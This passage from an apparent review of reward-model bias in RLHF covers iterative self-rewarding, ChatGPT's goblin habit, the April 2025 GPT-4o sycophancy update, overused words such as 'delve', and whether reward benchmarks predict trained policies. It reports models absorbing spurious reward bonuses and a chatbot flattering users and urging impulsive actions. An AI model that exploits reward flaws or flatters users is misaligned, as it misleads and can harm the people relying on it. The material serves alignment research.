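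This explains why, in their results, majority voting raised average accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4% but lowered the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 89.2% to 60.2%. The policy became more reliable on questions it already mostly got right and lost correct answers that had been in the minority.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues used the true answers to correct some of the wrong rewards during training:

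| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of those given to wrong answers | 66.6% |
| 30% of those given to wrong answers | 75.4% |
| 50% of those given to wrong answers | 83.1% |
| All of those given to wrong answers | 96.0% |
| All of those withheld from correct answers | 74.8% |

The table does not compare equal numbers of errors, because whenever the vote is wrong, the incorrect majority that is rewarded is at least as large as the correct minority that goes unrewarded. The controlled experiment held the error rate constant, so it is better evidence that over-rewarding is worse than under-rewarding.

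Letting several policies vote weakens the loop. With four policies trained on different questions, accuracy reached 71.5%, compared with 93.2% for training on the true answers. As with ensembles of reward models, voting doesn't remove mistakes that most members share.

### Limiting the build-up

Restarting from the original policy discards the distortion from earlier rounds, but it also discards their improvements in quality. A developer could compensate by optimising harder in the final round. If the offset comes from the labellers, this removes the benefit of restarting. In the standing example, one round at β = 0.05 raises the feature to 86%, the same level as four rounds at β = 0.2. Restarting is more useful against the reward models' own errors, because the final policy then depends only on the newest reward model.

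A compromise is to use a mixture of all earlier policies as the reference. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) averaged the weights of these policies in learned proportions. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds, using labels from a gold model with 10% reversed at random. Ordinary iterative DPO did best in the second round and got worse in the third, even though the labels were new and their errors favoured no particular feature. With the mixture, the final policy beat the supervised model in 68.4% of comparisons, against 63.0% when the learned average collapsed onto a single policy.

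They did not measure how often particular features appeared, but the recursion gives a rough estimate of how much such a reference could help. If averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the log-probabilities, and every earlier policy counts equally, the log-odds of the feature in the standing example still rise, but by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in successive rounds instead of by 1 each time. After four rounds, the feature's frequency is 47% instead of 86%.

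Developers can also remove the comparisons that teach the reward model a bias. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined its social chatbots over 15 generations with new labels. The team filtered comparisons by how much the two responses differed in length and number of emojis, to keep the reward model from overfitting to such features. Filtering reduces what the reward model can learn from labellers who like long answers or emojis. It also removes some of the evidence that could correct a length or emoji bonus the reward model learned elsewhere, so developers who filter this way still need to check how often those features appear in the policy's responses.

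## Cases from deployed chatbots

Developers seldom reveal which features a commercial chatbot's training rewards have favoured. OpenAI has done so twice after users noticed odd habits in ChatGPT, once for frequent mentions of goblins and once for flattery.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few of the creatures asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but was not alarmed at the time.

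Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation pointed to the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation) asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt alone could explain some of this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. Its coding agent, Codex, compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

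OpenAI does not report how large this bonus was. The comparison also does not show whether the bonus came from the creature words themselves or from playfulness, which the reward was meant to encourage. Outputs that mention goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. Scoring pairs that differ only in the creature word, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold text, would separate the two explanations.

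### Growth outside the rewarded setting

OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. The formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no growth without the Nerdy prompt. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means nearly equal odds multipliers, as one would expect if parameters shared by all prompts had raised the word's log-odds everywhere. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is the most natural reading, but OpenAI describes no training run without the reward, so some other part of training could have raised both rates.

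Growth among real users was much less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. The last two columns below show the bonus that would produce each rise, assuming the word stayed rare and the reward applied directly to that personality.

| Personality | Rise in "goblin" mentions | Bonus needed at β = 0.1 | Bonus needed at β = 0.02 |
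|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 3,881% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Quirky | 737% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Friendly | 265% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Default | 64% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Mentions fell in the Efficient and Professional personalities, so the habit seems to have spread mainly to settings that resemble Nerdy. The conversion depends on the KL coefficient, which OpenAI does not state, so nobody outside the company can work out the size of the offset. The same growth fits a bonus of 0.37 or one of 0.07.

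OpenAI's text doesn't give absolute rates either. A 175% rise could take a word from 1 in 100,000 responses to 2.75 in 100,000, which hardly any user would notice, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100.

### From one model to the next

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 dropped. This is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring the personality also removed the prompt that asked for playful language. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting.

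OpenAI attributes the model's increased use of creature words to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain a creature word, the model writes the word more often, and developers reuse its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

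How much those examples contributed is unknown. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, models that only imitated earlier outputs mostly kept a trait or lost some of it, so the reuse of outputs better explains why the habit survived than why it grew. The growth could have come from reusing mainly high-scoring outputs, or from the reward itself, since GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause.

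OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt and that some users had noticed the habit for at least a year. The habit may therefore be older than GPT-5.1, as OpenAI acknowledges.

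The distortion was large, but there was no measured loss of quality, and nothing here suggests that the answers became less accurate or useful. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless and possibly charming, but repeated references to goblins are irritating.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In the more serious case, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

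OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Simple arithmetic shows how a modest change in the mix could have this effect. The net offset on agreement is the weighted sum of the offsets in the separate signals. Suppose that the primary signal takes 0.2 off agreeing responses and user ratings add 0.6. With weights of 80% and 20%, the net offset is −0.04, and with weights of 70% and 30% it is +0.04. At β = 0.1, the first mix would cut the odds of agreement by a third and the second would raise them by half. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI published neither weights nor scores.)

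User ratings appear to favour flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and user reports, describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Validating advice made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants higher.

Before the release, the model's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations were fine, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was built on. If users rated flattering answers more highly, flattery would have improved the A/B results too. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI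 launched it because the users who had tried it responded well.

In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) also report that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily to this version than to its rivals. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

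Complaints began immediately. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and started a full rollback the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The rollback restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. If they are right, the reward signal added in April cannot explain all of the flattery.

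Distortion and loss of quality occur together here, as they do with agreement on false beliefs. OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic responses before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can say how large either was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not link these cases to the April update, which was live for only a few days.

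Outside researchers can track a behavior through training only when a developer publishes intermediate models. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled after DPO and persisted through later training.

### "Delve", "nuanced" and other overused words

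Overused words are easier to study than flattery because a program can count them. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that had become much more common in scientific abstracts since 2020 and that GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They found no evidence that the model's architecture or training data was responsible. An experiment on whether human raters prefer such words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

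Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested preference training more directly. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the Base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B and had each continue the text. Only the Instruct version had undergone preference training, using DPO.

| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words | Ratio |
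|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17 |

The largest ratios are rough, since a rate of 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the whole sample. "Radar" is probably an accident, because a few of the abstracts were about radar. But the general pattern is solid. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves.

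To find out whether labellers could have taught the model these words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from the Global South, where AI companies often hire labellers. Participants chose between two versions of an abstract, similar in length and content, one with many of the words and one with few. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs remained, and participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

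This evidence is weaker than it looks. The result is statistically significant if every rating counts as independent, but each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report the model's average, 52.4%, as highly significant, but they tested it against zero rather than 50%. Their test implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The version with more of the words won only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

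Even taken at face value, the preference is too small to explain the growth in a single round of optimization. A 52.4% win rate is a preference of about 0.10 in log-odds, which at β = 0.1 would multiply a feature's odds by 2.6. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, and the preference was measured for a whole group of such words. Repeated rounds or a weaker penalty could explain the difference, as could the instruction tuning and safety training that the Instruct version had also been through.

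### A Mandarin phrase traced through training

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin phrase *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") at more stages of training. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a collection of human texts. In all five open model families examined, supervised fine-tuning made the phrase more common than in the base model, and DPO raised its frequency further in the two families with a published DPO version. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the only source.

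In two public preference datasets, the preferred answers contained the phrase more often than the rejected ones, by 14.7% in Tülu 3 and 26.5% in OLMo 2. If few pairs have the phrase in both answers, these figures correspond to leans of about 0.14 and 0.24, close to the offset of 0.2 in the standing example. The leans are larger if such pairs are common. But a lean in the data can also reflect other differences between the answers, such as length.

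To avoid that problem, Peng and colleagues reordered the original sentence into "Y, not X" and kept only the pairs that a separate language model rated equally good on everything except the clarity of the construction. Three of five public reward models still scored "not X, but Y" higher in 73% to 78% of non-tied comparisons. One of the other two favoured the reordered version.

The phrase rarely made an answer wrong. Of its 307 uses in the commercial models' answers, four were defective and 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of 33 human uses. Peng and colleagues stress that their training evidence is observational. To test the cause directly, they propose retraining models from the same starting point with and without the phrase in the preference pairs.

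### Which habits come to light

Both of OpenAI's cases got past its routine checks. The goblin mentions did not lower an evaluation score or cause a spike in a training metric, and the company first counted them only because one researcher had asked. Small tests can easily miss such a habit. The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports asking five GPT models, ten times each, what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin, but ten responses without one are compatible with any rate up to about 26%. A tester would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a word that appears in one response in 10,000.

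Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models. User complaints cannot replace such measurements, because nobody knows how many conversations users had in total. Even a dated complaint may not identify the version of the model. In September 2026, for example, three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi released a replacement under the same name that repeated itself less.

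Published cases are also a biased sample. Companies explain the habits that users have already noticed, and a mention of a goblin is far more noticeable than an answer that is 10% longer or slightly too agreeable. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether small offsets distort nearly every chatbot or only a few, or how distortion grows with the size of the offset. Measuring that growth would take several training runs that differ only in the offset, with the offset measured in each.

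## Do ranking benchmarks predict the trained policy?

OpenAI found the source of its goblins only after training had spread them. Developers would rather reject a bad reward model before training a policy on it, and they usually use a benchmark to decide. A typical benchmark has a fixed set of prompts, each with one better response and one or more worse ones. Developers compare reward models by their ranking accuracy on these responses.

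Studies of whether such a benchmark is useful use much the same design. Researchers score a set of reward models on the benchmark, optimise the same starting policy against each one, measure the quality of the resulting policies, and correlate the benchmark scores with policy quality. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. Both range from −1 to 1.

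These studies measure the final quality of the policy, and hardly any measure how often particular features appear in its responses. An offset can change that frequency without changing quality. In the running example, reward models with and without the bonus lead to equally good policies at β = 0.1, but the feature appears in 45% of responses with the bonus and 10% without it. Even a benchmark that predicted final quality perfectly would not distinguish the two reward models.

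### A loose relationship in the early studies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. They scored each policy by its gain in gold score as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

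The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. So more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

If a proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would tell a developer everything. True reward would then rise by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise, and Wen and colleagues compute numerically how that fraction depends on accuracy. Their equations in fact have a simple solution:

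fraction = cos²(π × accuracy)

An accuracy of 75% against noise-free labels corresponds to a fraction of 50%, and an accuracy of 85% to 79%. The measured results did not always follow this curve. As best-of-n selection became stronger, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some that were about as accurate as those used with the first. Independent normal noise cannot make the gold score fall, so the proxies must have had another kind of error that accuracy did not measure.

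The choice of test data also mattered, in ways that differed between the two methods:

- Using test responses from the model that was to be optimised raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.
- For PPO, the most informative comparisons set a high-ranking response against a middling one. For best-of-n, they set a middling response against a poor one.
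- Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results on mathematics. PPO trains on all kinds of prompt at once, so what the policy learns on one kind can affect another.
- Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

Random label flips are a favourable test of whether accuracy predicts the trained policy, because they don't bias the reward towards any particular feature. The ten reward models presumably differed mostly in how noisy they were, and noise lowers accuracy on almost any test set. Public reward models differ in many other ways.

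In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine public reward models. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt and reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response, labeled as preferred, with another of randomly chosen rank, labeled as rejected. They then used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's pairs, and collected 12,190 votes on the policies through Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses.

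The PPE benchmark combines human votes on existing chatbots' responses with problems that have checkable answers. Its reported Pearson correlation with the trained policies' Arena scores is 0.77. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of Arena scores, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

Frick and colleagues put the prompt categories on a common scale and found that, for nearly every metric, a reward model's low category scores predicted the outcome of training better than its average or high ones. The correlation reached 0.80 for accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training.

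Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they are a random sample, a measured value of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried many metrics and categories on the same nine models, and the highest of many measured correlations tends to exceed its true value. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, because the team picked popular models that did well on it, which left little variation in its scores to predict anything with.

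This study came closer to measuring distortion when the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for response style. The correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on the checkable problems stayed the same. So accuracy on human votes probably predicted the Arena scores partly because it reflected a reward model's tendency to favour a style that voters like.

### High scores that did not carry over to PPO

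*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished. On most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25% accuracy.

A further 102 prompts, called Ties, have several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. Part of the score on these prompts depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This test detects only large arbitrary bonuses. If wrong answers score a point lower, a bonus of 0.2 for one colour still passes.

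The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet gone through preference training. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average performance on seven tasks was 0.87. They chose this fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many answers right that their 16 responses differed too little to distinguish the reward models. The correlation may well be weaker for the models that developers now care about.

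They then trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tasks, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
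| Same, but with deliberately poor training (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same family, but other training prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models built on a different base, Llama 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-n results, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. The two reward models trained on other prompts also did well on the benchmark and lagged in PPO, but their best-of-n results were unremarkable.

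The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO outcome, calculated from the individual results, is 0.72 across all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. Within the group of nine, benchmark scores span 19 points and PPO outcomes only 1.2, with no sign that a higher benchmark score helps. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to rule out terrible reward models, but not to choose among decent ones for PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four other benchmark scores, including RewardBench and PPE.

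The 16 candidates came from the model that PPO started from, so the Llama-based reward models evidently ranked that model's responses well, which is all best-of-n requires. PPO also depends on the gaps between scores, and it keeps moving the policy towards new responses that the reward model must score too.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so a late collapse can't explain the low scores. These policies never improved much. Lowering the KL coefficient to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. The experiment doesn't show whether the score gaps were too small or whether the reward models misjudged the new responses.

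A reward offset may also have contributed. On 977 prompts, reward models ranked text from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did. PPO could amplify this preference and pull a Tülu policy towards Llama-like text, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

### Small score gaps slow training down

Razin and colleagues explain how a reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be of little help in training. Suppose a policy writes responses A and B equally often, and B is better. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51 and another scores them 0 and 1, so both rank them correctly. But in the simplest model of gradient training, where each response has its own logit, the log-odds of B over A rise at half the score gap, so training starts 100 times faster with the second reward model. The second reward model could misrank many other pairs and still improve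 the policy sooner, provided the policy seldom writes the responses in those pairs.

Their general measure is the reward variance: the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer, and the result holds whatever the reward model's accuracy.

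Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the first reward model in the example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling does not help if a reward model separates some responses widely but barely distinguishes those that a particular policy writes. Such a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several small Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy.

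In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. They used the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold model, a stand-in for true quality. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a flattened copy of the gold model that kept its ranking but squeezed its scores together. The table shows four of the seven reward functions.

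| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on dataset responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold model | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

True reward rose much more slowly with the flattened gold model than with less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy raised true reward more than the gold model itself did. After one epoch, across the five proxies and the flattened gold model, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

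The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is bad, because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward function with low variance to break the usual link between accuracy and variance. The proxies' advantage was also temporary. With longer training, true reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall. More accurate reward models generally reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

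Reward variance has a serious weakness as a predictor of distortion, because an offset also adds to it. A yes/no bonus unrelated to quality adds p(1 − p)δ², which in the standing example is 0.0036 on top of a variance of 1. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good, all the variance comes from the offset, and a higher variance only makes the feature spread faster. RM-Gemma-2B, one of the four public reward models, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true reward did not rise accordingly.

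### Forgiving errors that probably do little harm

Shang and colleagues keep accuracy as the basis but stop counting some of the mistakes. Since responses that score below the policy's average generally lose probability in training, misranking two of them should matter little. Harm-aware accuracy therefore counts a comparison as correct if

highest score of a rejected response < the larger of (score of the preferred response, policy's average score on the prompt)

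Suppose the policy's average score is 0. If a reward model scores the preferred response −1.0 and the rejected one −0.5, it makes an error by the ordinary count but not by this one. If it scores them 0.3 and 0.5, it makes an error by both. A developer has to sample from the policy to estimate its average score, but this takes little compute compared with a training run.

Harm-aware accuracy was tested by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models with RLOO, with three runs per combination. ArmoRM served as the gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also typically gave a gain closer to the best achievable than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was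 likely to write did not consistently help.

Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The choice of gold model probably doesn't explain this, since a different gold model and a GPT judge gave similar trends. RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of the outcome than comparisons from the policy's training prompts.

Harm-aware accuracy is even less sensitive to a small offset than ordinary accuracy. In the standing example, the bonus flips the ranking of 1.0% of pairs. About 43% of those flips are not counted as errors because the response with the feature still scores below the policy's average, which leaves errors in only 0.6% of pairs. But training amplifies the bonus regardless of where the flips occur.

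### Correct rankings for the wrong reasons

Favouring a feature can also raise a reward model's benchmark score. If the better response in a pair happens to be the one with bullet points, a bonus for bullet points helps the model rank the pair correctly.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in generative reward models, which are language models that write out a comparison of two responses before judging which is better. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly picks a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply uses a bulleted list.

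Two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had accuracies within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. When a Qwen3-8B policy was trained against each in the same way, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on a mix of general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance on these tasks collapsed with RRM-32B.

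Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reasoning behind each correct verdict with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the reasoning missed the decisive point in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Training Qwen3-14B further on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but raised the share of correct verdicts with faulty reasoning from 40% to 47%. When they rewarded only correct verdicts whose reasoning matched the reference, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29%.

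The collapse is good evidence that equal accuracy does not guarantee equal results. The evidence that faulty reasoning caused it is weaker, because the two reward models differed in more than their reasoning and a written explanation may not reveal what decided the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also produced the reference explanations, which may be why its own rate of faulty reasoning on HelpSteer3 was the lowest, at 5.6%.

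### How much the studies disagree

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on personal preferences, using pairs of responses that are similar in general quality but of which only one meets a particular user's needs. Ma and colleagues also optimised a Qwen model of half a billion parameters against each of six reward models. Benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the results of best-of-16 and 0.37 with those of PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two older benchmarks of personal preferences. But with only six reward models, about one in four random orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.37. Ma and colleagues call their rankings statistically robust because they measured each model's accuracy to within about three points, but that precision doesn't show how the correlation would change with six other reward models.

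The next table gives a rough 95% range for the main correlations, treating the reward models in each study as independent.

| Study | Predictor | Optimisation | Reward models | Correlation | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues | PPE | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.2 to 0.95 |
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench accuracy | PPO | 10 | 0.61 | 0 to 0.9 |
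| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | RLOO | 6 | 0.83 | 0.1 to 0.98 |
| Shang and colleagues | Harm-aware accuracy | RLOO | 13 | below 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.8 (for 0.4) |
| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.6 to 0.9 |

Only the best-of-16 result is precise, though many of the reward models behind it share a base model or training data. The ranges for the other results overlap so much that chance could explain much of the disagreement.

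The optimisation method probably explains some of the rest. The DPO experiment is closer to best-of-n than to PPO, because the reward models only ranked 16 responses from the starting model. The sizes of their scores had no effect, and they never scored what the policy wrote later. Accuracy measures ranking, so it makes sense that the highest correlations for ranking benchmarks come from the two experiments that used only ranks.

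Including a few very bad reward models also makes almost any benchmark look predictive, as the 17 PPO runs show. Shang and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, so a narrow range probably doesn't explain their low correlations. A mismatch between public reward models and the four policies is a more plausible explanation, given how badly the Llama-based reward models did with a Tülu policy.

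The studies also seem to disagree on whether test responses should come from the policy itself. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit, while Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' responses could be misleading. This may be because they made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which should make a reward model worse on responses from any model, so it hardly matters which model's responses are used for testing. Razin and colleagues instead varied the source of the training responses, and the reward model with the highest accuracy on dataset responses had the lowest on the policy's own. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so a developer choosing among them should test them on responses from the policy that they will train.

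## Measuring the offset and the top of the score range directly

A developer who has responses from the policy can measure an offset directly in their scores instead of through its effect on ranking accuracy. This takes far less data, because ranking accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher and whether that matches a noisy label.

### Lost accuracy or a gap in scores

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the offset in the standing example, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The sample needed is

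7.85 × variance of one observation / (average effect)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

To look for lost accuracy, the developer scores labelled pairs with the reward model and with a copy that has no offset. The two disagree on 1.0% of pairs, and on each of those exactly one of them matches the label. The difference between them is therefore 1 or −1 on 1.0% of pairs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.010. Its average is the lost accuracy, 0.05 percentage points or 0.0005. The test needs

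7.85 × 0.010 / 0.0005² ≈ 310,000 labelled pairs

In practice there is no offset-free copy to compare against. Comparing the measured accuracy with the known ceiling of 72.5% instead would take about 6 million pairs, because the label noise would no longer cancel out.

To look for a gap in scores, the developer compares the average score of responses with the feature to the average of those without it. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the difference between one response from each has a variance of 2. The test needs

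7.85 × 2 / 0.2² ≈ 390 responses of each kind

or about 400 with the feature and 400 without, and no human labels. Since only 10% of responses have the feature, finding 400 of them means sampling about 4,000. A test that uses every response as it comes needs about 2,200 in total. With many prompts, the developer should first subtract each prompt's average score, or differences between prompts will add noise.

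Using matched rewrites takes even fewer scored responses. If the developer rewrites each response to remove the feature, and the rewriting also changes the score at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 50 pairs are enough. The advantage of measuring the offset directly, rather than through accuracy, grows as the offset shrinks, because halving δ multiplies the number of labelled pairs needed by eight but the number of scored responses by only four.

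### When the feature accompanies quality

A gap in average scores isn't necessarily an offset, because it includes any true difference in quality.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this by having a language model rewrite each response to change only the feature. But rewriting changes other things too. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The opening vowel should not itself affect the score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

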